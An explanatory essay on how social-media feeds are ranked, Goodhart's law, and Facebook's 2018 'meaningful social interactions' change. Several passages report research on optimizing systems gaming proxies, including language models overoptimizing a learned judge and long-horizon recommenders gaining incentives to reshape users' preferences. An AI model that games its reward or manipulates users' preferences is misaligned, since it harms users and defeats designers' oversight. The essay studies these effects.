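# Feed-ranking experiments and changes of ranking objective as tests of harm from recommender systems

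## How feeds are ranked, and three explanations of harm

Recommender systems are programs that choose the few items a particular person sees from more than anyone could look through. On social media the items are posts, and they appear in the feed, the scrolling list a user sees on opening the app. The simplest kind, a chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, with little or no further selection. A ranked feed uses an algorithm to order posts by how it predicts the user will respond to them. Instagram and Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) switched to ranked feeds in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, and most large platforms now rely on them, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that came out of a workshop with people from seven platforms.

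Critics blame ranking for anger, misinformation and hostility between political camps. An angry feed may reflect the ranking, the accounts the user chose to follow, or political events at the time, so looking at a feed does not establish the cause. A better test is to change the ranking and see what else changes. Platforms and academics have run many such experiments, and platforms have sometimes changed the ranking for everyone at once.

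### From candidate posts to a feed

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. According to *Facebook Feed AI system*, Meta's public description of the ranker (updated in June 2026), Facebook's pool holds posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a lightweight model cuts it to about 500. X also draws candidates from accounts the user does not follow.

Machine-learning models then estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, hide it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, the number of points the formula gives to that action, and adds up the results:

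**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action)**

Cunningham and colleagues describe a sum like this as the core of a typical ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Facebook's much-criticized 2018 change mostly altered the weights.

X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing by copied link, −43.2 for a click on "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take that action, so some readers were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report needs a large weight to affect the ranking because its average probability, according to X's engineers, is less than a thousandth of that of a like.

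To show how much the ranking depends on the weights, we can score two posts with invented probabilities using X's August weights for likes, replies and reports, then score them again with the reply weight lowered from 5 to 1.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
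| Insult aimed at a politician | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.123 | 0.003 |

The insult ranks highest under the first set of weights but not under the second, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

Platforms adjust the scores before sorting posts from highest to lowest. An integrity demotion lowers the rank of a post that the platform judges likely to be false, hateful or otherwise harmful. For some categories of these posts, X shows the post only to the author's followers. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that no one author fills the feed.

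### Objective, metric and optimization pressure

The statement "Facebook maximizes engagement" contains several claims. Engagement means recorded user actions, such as likes, comments, reshares, clicks and viewing time. The objective is the quantity that engineers build a ranking algorithm to raise, such as the weighted sum above. A metric is a measurement used as a proxy for what the platform or the user wants. Platforms can record that a user replied to a post but not whether the post was worth reading, and a furious reply counts the same as a grateful one.

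Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of that gap. Researchers used a standard scale to survey 715 X users on 19 personal values, then scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which companies pursue objectives: the terms in the ranking formula, the results of one- or two-week tests used to decide whether to launch a feature, team goals over six to twelve months, and company-wide goals such as revenue or daily active users. A platform can rank by predicted comments and still choose between two rankers by which one brings people back more often.

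Optimization pressure is how strongly and precisely the system selects posts that score high on its objective. It depends partly on the size of the pool of candidate posts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten posts scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 500 about 3.0. Optimization pressure also depends on how accurately the system predicts responses. If predicted and actual responses correlate at 0.2, the post with the highest predicted response out of 500 will, on average, draw an actual response only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 3.0).

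The 0.2 figure comes from a platform at the workshop, which reported it for models that predict how users will answer survey questions about individual posts, though better predictions are possible in some cases. So a company that replaced predicted clicks with predicted survey answers would change its metric. It would also weaken its optimization pressure, unless it could predict the answers as well as the clicks.

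### What X and Meta disclose about their current rankers

X's code release of 13 August 2026 is unusually detailed. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that the company said it wanted people to be able to check whether a platform was limiting their reach. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds a user will spend on a post. Each predicted second had a weight of only 0.004.

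By early December, the weight of a like had changed to 0.708 and that of "not interested" to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows the public code. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged. The "not interested" penalty grew in absolute size but fell from about 86 times the weight of a like in August to about 79 times.

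X may soon give viewing time more weight in ranking. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, with uncertain effects on users' feeds. Better prediction would increase optimization pressure, while giving time more weight would change the metric. It would be hard to distinguish these two changes by comparing feeds before and after.

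The weights are also easier to interpret than the probabilities, which come from Phoenix, a large model that X describes as based on its Grok AI system. A list of weights doesn't explain why Phoenix predicts that a certain user will reply to a certain post. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* gives a similar reason for doubting that releasing part of the code would bring clarity.

Meta's documents describe what goes into its feed ranking but not how the inputs are weighted. In its system card, Meta says that the feed orders posts by what a user will find "most valuable and relevant", and that its models help select posts the user is likely to engage with. The stated aim is therefore value, and Meta relies heavily on engagement to measure it. In a longer account of Feed ranking, Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models. One predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact"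 with a post, through some mix of commenting, reacting, sharing and viewing time. Another is trained on surveys and predicts whether the user would call the post worth their time. Predictions that a post is problematic also affect the final order. Meta sorts the models into broad groups by how well they indicate value and lists them alphabetically within each group, so readers can't work out how much a comment counts relative to a like.

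### How experiments measure an effect

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign users to different feeds. With enough users, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, followed accounts and everything else, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Platforms can run a longer version of this experiment by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on an older or simpler product, often for months or years. Several platforms have kept holdout groups on a largely chronological feed, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend substantially less time on the platform.

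Researchers often express effects in standard deviations so that outcomes measured on different scales can be compared. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.24 standard deviations more out-group animosity, meaning hostility toward the opposing political side. If animosity followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would sit at about the 59th percentile of the chronological feed, a noticeable but modest shift.

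Studies measure attitudes as well as content. The usual attitude measure in this literature is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Survey respondents rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 85 and the other party 20 has a gap of 65 points. If gaps in a sample have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a change of 3 points.

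Attitudes are much harder to change than feeds. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change polarization or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. If an experiment finds no change on the thermometer, ranking may be harmless, or the experiment may have been too small or too short to detect the harm.

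### Three explanations and what would tell them apart

If ranked feeds do contain more hostility than people want, one possible cause is optimization itself. On this *optimization explanation*, any measurable target diverges from what people care about once a system optimizes for it hard enough. This would eventually happen with likes, comments and survey answers, though in different ways.

The *metric explanation* is that harm comes from ranking for the wrong target. When Twitter released code in 2023, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued that ranking by involuntary behavior, such as pausing over a post, amplifies trashy content that people would never choose to share. Deliberate actions may be no safer as targets, since participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that sharing was often associated with low quality,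 especially for posts with long chains of reshares. If the metric explanation is right, a platform with a good metric can optimize for it as strongly as it likes without causing harm.

The *supply-and-demand explanation* holds that ranking contributes little to the harm, and that feeds are hostile mainly because people follow hostile accounts, enjoy hostile posts, or live in a political culture that produces little else. There is a precedent in research on YouTube, where studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many observers had earlier thought that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to those channels.

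The explanations imply different results for three kinds of change:

| Change to the feed | Optimization explanation | Metric explanation | Supply-and-demand explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking removed | Harm falls | Harm falls, if the old metric was a bad one | Little change |
| New weights, equally strong ranking | Harm persists, perhaps in another form | Harm rises or falls with the weights | Little change |
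| Stronger ranking, same metric | Harm rises | Harm rises on a bad metric, not on a good one | Little change |

To distinguish the optimization explanation from the metric explanation, an experiment can strengthen the ranking on a metric that looks harmless under weak ranking. If harm appears, that is evidence against the metric explanation. Strengthening the ranking on a bad metric would not distinguish the two, since both imply more harm.

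Changing the ranking weights while optimizing just as strongly is also a good test. If the new weights reduce hostility, a defender of the optimization explanation can still argue that the harm has shifted to a kind nobody measured, or that the new ranking optimizes less strongly than the old one. Both objections are reasonable, and experimenters can check them by measuring several kinds of harm and reporting how accurately the system predicts its new target.

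The most common experiment switches users from a ranked feed to a chronological one, which removes both the engagement metric and nearly all of the selection pressure. A drop in hostility would therefore fit the optimization explanation and the metric explanation equally well. It would not rule out the demand explanation either. Milli and colleagues point out that users may prefer the angrier posts from accounts they follow, in which case the ranker was showing them what they would have picked anyway. They asked participants about each tweet for that reason.

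A finding that hostility did not change would be ambiguous as well. The ranked feeds in such experiments use integrity demotions and other quality terms in addition to predicted engagement, and chronological versions keep only some of those demotions and terms. Turning the ranking off could remove the harm done by the engagement weights but also let in harmful posts that the demotions had held down, with a net effect near zero. Users also spend less time on the platform when the feed is chronological, so they see fewer posts of every kind.

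The explanations are easy to confuse, as the study of 715 X users shows. Stanford HAI introduces it with a claim about pressure: the better the algorithm reads a user's behavior, the further it drifts from what the user cares about. But the study compared the "For You" feed with the feed of followed accounts, which differ in metric, pressure and the pool of posts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pressure.

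## Why pursuing a measurable target could harm users

In both the optimization explanation and the metric explanation, a system may raise a measurement without raising what the measurement stands for. Theorists have developed several versions of this idea, which differ on when strong ranking does harm.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known version of this problem comes from monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that central banks in several countries had targeted a monetary measure that moved with inflation, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases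 to be a good measure."

Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities the law concerns are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In a chronological feed, comments may be a good sign that a post is worthwhile. Once a ranker rewards comments, the feed fills with different posts and people have a reason to write posts that attract comments, so the old correlation may not hold.

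*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and illustrates the first, *regressional*, with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so some of the tall recruits will play badly, though on average they will still be better than a random group. The same example can illustrate the other three. In the *extremal* case, the coach picks the very tallest people alive, who may have trouble walking, so the usual correlation between height and skill no longer holds. In the *causal* case, the coach gives players thick-soled shoes, which increase their measured height but not their skill. In the *adversarial* case, players lie about their height.

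Optimizing harder for a measure that correlates imperfectly with the true goal isn't necessarily harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the true goal plus an error. How the measure relates to the goal among the highest-scoring options then depends on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a case where the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. They call this case benign because the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the score, even though the measure becomes less and less informative among the top scores. If the errors are independent of the goal and have half its variance, about two thirds of any very high score comes from the goal.

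Large errors in the measure can also be more common than large values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the measure and the goal can then become negatively correlated among the top scores, so selecting more strictly gives worse results. As a rough limit for such cases, they suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. The limit is about the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. A feed that shows the best 10 of 500 candidate posts selects the top 2%, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9998 to stay within the limit.

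The claim that every measurable target fails when optimized hard enough is therefore too strong as a mathematical statement, but it does describe some real systems. *CHASE* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained language models to score well with a learned judge. Past a certain point, more training lowered the models' scores with a separate reference judge.

Nobody can tell from the mathematics which case a given feed is in. Researchers could find out by asking users to rate posts at every level of the ranking score. If the ratings kept rising up to the highest scores, that would be evidence against the harmful form of the law for that metric.

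### A user with an impulsive and a reflective self

Goodhart's law does not explain why engagement in particular should mislead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a psychological reason, which is that people can keep consuming something without quite meaning to. It compares a platform to a kind host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips, takes this as a sign of enjoyment, and refills it. In the paper's model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

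The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgment counts as what the user really wants. After each item the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability *p*, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave.

As a simplified example of the conflict, suppose a user continues after each item with probability *p* and otherwise stops. The average session then has 1/(1 − *p*) items. Suppose also that the time spent on each item counts as a loss of 0.3.

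| Content | Chance of continuing | Items viewed | Value per item | Net value of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clips | 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 × (0.35 − 0.3) = 0.5 |
| Science videos | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 |

A ranker that maximizes items viewed picks the gossip, although the user gets almost three times as much out of the science videos.

In this example every item has some value, however long the session lasts. In the paper's own model the reflective self eventually has enough. After each item it wants to go on with probability *q*, and once it is done, further items bring no value but still use up time. A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*, where *v* is its average value and *W* is what the user could have gained by doing something else. The second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of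 which costs the user *W*:

**session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away altogether. The table below applies the formulas to two invented kinds of content, with *q* = 0.8 and *W* = 1. The value of the first kind is always 2, while the second becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish (*v* = 2 + 0.8*p*).

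| Moreishness *p* | Session length | Utility, value fixed | Utility, value rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

When *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from five items to six in both cases. One user is worse off and the other is better off, but the platform can't tell which is which from session length. If it keeps trying to lengthen sessions, engagement climbs until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

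The model gives some support to both explanations of harm. In the last column, optimizing a little for session length helps the user, but optimizing a lot hurts, as the optimization explanation implies. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even fully maximizing engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. They also identify a failure that can occur without the impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos can hold people longer than one short video that would have served them better.

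*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) finds that users can teach an algorithm to stop offering tempting items by refusing them, but only if they look far enough ahead, because each refusal means giving up something now for a later benefit. Other users end up following the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm, which is a reason to take seriously X's "not interested" button and its large negative weight.

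Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out what kind of content it has. One is to survey people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if *p* is greater than *q*, satisfaction falls with session length beyond some point, and if *q* is greater, satisfaction eventually rises. Another is to insert a suggested break, which should make little difference to people who still want to be there but lead many who are merely hooked to leave. If satisfaction rose with session length and breaks changed nothing, moreishness would be a poor explanation for any remaining harm.

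A rise in engagement alone would be weak evidence about whether users were better or worse off. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary content campaign, meant to serve users' welfare, increased engagement. The campaign exposed people to different items, and the data from their responses helped the recommender match content to users better. The paper leaves open whether users ended up better off.

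This model can also explain only some of the harm from political hostility, because it counts only losses to the user, as judged by the user's reflective self. If someone still wants, on reflection, to read insults about the other party, the model counts no loss, even if the insults harm other people. To apply the model to angry posts, researchers would have to show that the people reading them would, on reflection, prefer not to see them.

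### A target that leaves something out

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts from everything the designer cares about, so it can include harm to a community. Its two main assumptions are that the system's target, or proxy, covers only some of these things, and that all of them draw on a shared, limited resource, so past some point more of one means less of another.

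Their illustration is a content recommender whose designers care about four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. With invented starting values, and with no quantity allowed below zero, optimization might go like this:

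| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the feed begins with plenty of diversity and well-being and hardly any revenue. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses three units of the resource, but raising it from 6 to 7 uses thirteen. Each further gain in the proxy takes more from diversity and well-being, and eventually the losses outweigh the gain. The optimizer continues because its target doesn't include those losses.

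The theorem generalizes this. It assumes that utility and resource use both increase with every quantity, that the optimizer eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum, and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility to that level or below if one of the omitted quantities can fall far enough. This holds whichever route the optimizer takes. In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

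Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove three remedies under some further conditions on the shapes of the utility and resource functions:

- **Hold the omitted quantities fixed.** If the optimizer can't touch diversity or well-being, any gain in a proxy that values the other two correctly is a gain in total utility.
- **Keep updating the proxy.** At each step the designer includes the quantities that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. In the table these are revenue and engagement quality at the start, and diversity and well-being once the feed has passed the 5-5-5-5 point. This works if the optimizer sacrifices omitted quantities only to gain on the proxy, and if it moves slowly compared with the designer's checks. Without the first of these conditions, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.
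- **Do both.** If the designer regularly updates the proxy to cover the most and least valuable quantities at the margin, and the optimizer holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

The second remedy resembles what platforms do when they revise their weights, but it is hard to do well. To update the proxy correctly, designers have to know how much well-being currently matters, and they left well-being out because they couldn't measure it. Occasional surveys might be good enough for revising weights, even if they are too sparse for ranking individual posts.

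The theorem applies to every platform, since none has a complete target, but it shows only that utility falls eventually. It therefore supports the optimization explanation less strongly than it first appears to. A defender of the metric explanation can accept the theorem and reply that a reasonably good metric, optimized only as hard as platforms actually do, is still raising utility toward 20.

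Suppose a chronological feed sits at the first row of the table and a heavily optimized one at the third. An experiment comparing them would find no difference in total utility, because both would score 16, although a moderately ranked feed would beat both. To see the rise and the fall, researchers need to test at least three strengths of ranking on the same metric and measure the things that metric omits. If those things held steady or improved as the ranking got stronger, that would count against the assumption that they compete with engagement for a shared resource, at least over the range tested.

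### Does harm come from pursuing goals, or from bad goals?

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) make a broader argument in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, using recommenders as an early example. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, particularly in combination. These are the extent to which a system can achieve a goal without being told how (*underspecification*), acts without a person in between (*directness of impact*), behaves as if built to achieve a quantifiable objective (*goal-directedness*), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal (*long-term planning*).

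An ordinary feed ranker has much of the first three. Engineers choose the weights but not the posts, nobody approves each feed, and a single score determines the order. The ranker has little of the fourth if it scores each post by the viewer's predicted response to that post, as the formula that X published does.

The evidence from social media is too weak to support the argument. Chan and colleagues write that people suspect social media of worsening mental health, polarization and fake news, but acknowledge evidence on both sides. They also concede that many of these harms involve no algorithm trained to act over a long period. They are more concerned about recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward over time. Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed such recommenders when the paper appeared.

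A ranker that maximizes clicks over a long period can have an incentive to change the user's preferences. Suppose a user clicks on 20% of gardening posts and 10% of political posts, but a month of political posts would raise the political rate to 40%. A ranker that maximizes the chance of the next click shows gardening, while one that maximizes clicks over a year shows politics. Chan and colleagues cite several papers showing that systems that optimize over long periods have incentives to change preferences and beliefs. In a deliberately simple simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that optimizing a measure can become harmful when recommendations alter the user's preferences, a danger that tests on fixed datasets can't reveal.

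A bad goal is enough to explain most of the familiar complaints about feeds, though. A spreadsheet that sorted posts by their number of furious replies would promote anger with almost no agency. The incentive to change users, however, comes from planning and could remain under a better metric. A ranker that plans over a long horizon and is rewarded for satisfaction in surveys might do well by making its users easier to please.

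Planning ahead isn't harmful in itself. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform on which most users like popular content and a minority prefer niche content. In this model, optimizing for engagement can greatly reduce users' utility. But if the platform looks far enough ahead, a policy that takes utility into account comes close to the best possible utility and engagement at the same time.

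Pursuing a goal can also turn a small mistake in the goal into a large one. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward is correct except that it also gives a system credit for reaching an intermediate step, one twentieth as much as for reaching the real goal. After reaching the goal, the system must wait a very long time before it can get more reward, so it gets more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. A feed that rewarded comments as a step toward friendship could go wrong in the same way, and the fault would seem to lie in both the goal and its pursuit.

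The agency argument would be much weaker for feeds if short-horizon and long-horizon rankers with the same weights caused the same harms and neither changed users' tastes. It would also be weaker if new weights removed the harm while the horizon and the strength of optimization stayed the same. Chan and colleagues call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can study when it accompanies harm. The planning horizon would be a sensible place to start, because engineers can lengthen it without changing the weights.

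## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed ranking to a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, which it called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Platforms seldom explain such changes in detail, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators and Congress. Journalists who read them could describe how staff had chosen the weights and what staff later thought of the results.

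### Why Facebook wanted a new target

Facebook said it made the change to improve users' well-being. In *Hard Questions* (2017), a Facebook post on whether social media is bad for people, two of the company's social scientists reviewed the research. According to *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017), they concluded that passively consuming posts can harm people's mood, but interacting with others, especially close friends, can improve their well-being. The following month, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favor posts likely to start conversations and posts from friends and family, and would show fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

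In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal memos and training videos to show a less public reason for the change. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer original posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users would eventually stop using Facebook. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, teams never worked out why the numbers fell, although they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

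The two motives are compatible. One employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But they require different measures of success. Facebook would have had to ask people whether they were better off, whereas it could count comments automatically every day, and it adopted a count as its metric.

### How staff chose the weights

Facebook decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions the News Feed's goal, and staff had a set of weights by the end of December. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report (Metz, 2021), describes the work based on an internal note dated 21 December. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on the kind of interaction. Many people placed little value on having their posts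 reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

Staff also looked at experiments in which Facebook had arranged for some posts to get a few more likes or comments than usual. They used the results to estimate how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore only partly reflected how much an action meant to people. They also reflected how well it kept people posting, which Facebook was struggling to do in 2017. Before the launch, Facebook tested the scale at several strengths on a subset of users.

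Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the note mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments. A respondent could truthfully say that comments from friends were meaningful without thinking of insults. Litt, Zhao and colleagues, in *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, later asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical effect on people's lives, which a count of comments doesn't measure.

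Press accounts of the weights differ. Here are the figures from Metz, from Hagey and Horwitz, and from CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* (2021):

| Action | Metz | Hagey and Horwitz | CBS News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 5 for a reply to an invite, 30 for an "RSVP" | 15 |
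| Comment | 30 if "significant" | 30 if "significant" | 15, or 30 with a photo, video or link |

Metz's figures have the clearest origin because they come from the December 2017 note, which lists them as the final weights for the first half of 2018. The note also defines a "significant" comment, message or reshare as one with at least five tokens (roughly, words) or, for reshares and messages, a photo or video. CBS News attributes its list to an undated document about the start of the change, and Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal point system without giving its date. Facebook revised the metric several times, so the lists may describe different versions.

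The comment weights may also conflict less than they seem to, because the 15 points in the CBS list could be for comments too short to count as significant. Even then, a long comment without a picture would get 30 points in one account and 15 in another. The figures for invitations can't all be right for the same version, but invitations have little to do with the complaints about anger. The accounts agree on likes and reactions, and in all of them a substantial comment is worth at least 15 likes. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like because it took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression.

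Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. According to Metz, it multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If interactions between friends counted in full, a significant comment was worth 30 points from a friend, 15 from a fellow group member and 9 from a stranger. So a stranger's comment could count for more than a friend's emoji reaction, even though the survey had found that people cared more about who was interacting than how.

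### A worked example

Suppose that post A draws 200 likes and 5 comments, and post B draws 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 comments. If every comment is significant and everyone involved is a friend of the author, the scores are:

**A = (200 × 1) + (5 × 30) = 350**

**B = (40 × 1) + (20 × 5) + (30 × 30) = 1,040**

Post B has fewer than half as many responses as post A but scores three times as high. The next table changes one thing at a time.

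| Change | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weights, all friends | 350 | 1,040 |
| Angry reactions worth 0 | 350 | 940 |
| Comments worth 15 | 275 | 590 |
| Post B's responses all from strangers | 350 | 312 |

Setting the weight of angry reactions to zero, as Facebook eventually did in 2020, takes only 100 points off post B, because 900 of its points come from comments. Post A would overtake it only if a comment were worth less than 2.4 points, or less than 6.4 points if angry reactions already counted for zero. Applying the multiplier for strangers puts post A ahead. That multiplier could have lowered the ranking of some quarrels between strangers, but not of quarrels among friends.

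These scores use actual responses, but the ranker uses predicted ones, so post B would rank highest for the people most likely to join the argument. CBS News describes an internal report from December 2019 on users who commented on a post to express dissatisfaction, unaware that the system treated their comments as meaningful engagement and showed them more posts like it.

### What Facebook's own tests and surveys found

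The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests run in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a more favorable research note from November 2019, according to which MSI increased likes and comments between users, daily use, revenue and time spent looking at News Feed throughout 2018. The two accounts can both be right about time only if time on Facebook fell while time in News Feed rose, which is possible, since people also use Facebook for groups, events and video. If time in the feed did rise, Facebook gave up less than Zuckerberg's announcement had implied.

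Results also varied by country. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and they thought recommending more video would make up the loss. By the end of September, Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Engagement and reported quality therefore seem to have moved in opposite directions, as they can in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The surveys are weak evidence about the cause, because users might have grown unhappier with Facebook that summer under any ranking. The public had learned in March that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users.

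The closeness multipliers do seem to have worked as intended. According to an internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz write that the rewards for reshares and comments outweighed this benefit. Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. The multipliers and the action weights were separate parts of the formula, so Facebook could in principle have kept the multipliers and lowered the value of a comment or a reshare, which somewhat supports the metric explanation.

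### How publishers and parties responded

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts now spread the most. He cited a BuzzFeed article about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with one another about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

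At the launch weights, 16,000 significant comments and 13,000 plain reshares would be worth 545,000 points before any discount for strangers, the same as 545,000 likes. Even if every response came from a stranger, the total would be 163,500 points.

Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own staff looked into his complaint. Metz describes a November 2018 memo in which a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and domains. The analysis was correlational, so something else, such as dramatic news, might have attracted both the clicks and the unhappy comments. The researcher still worried about the incentive, and predicted that some publishers would do the right thing while others would maximize profits at their readers'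 expense.

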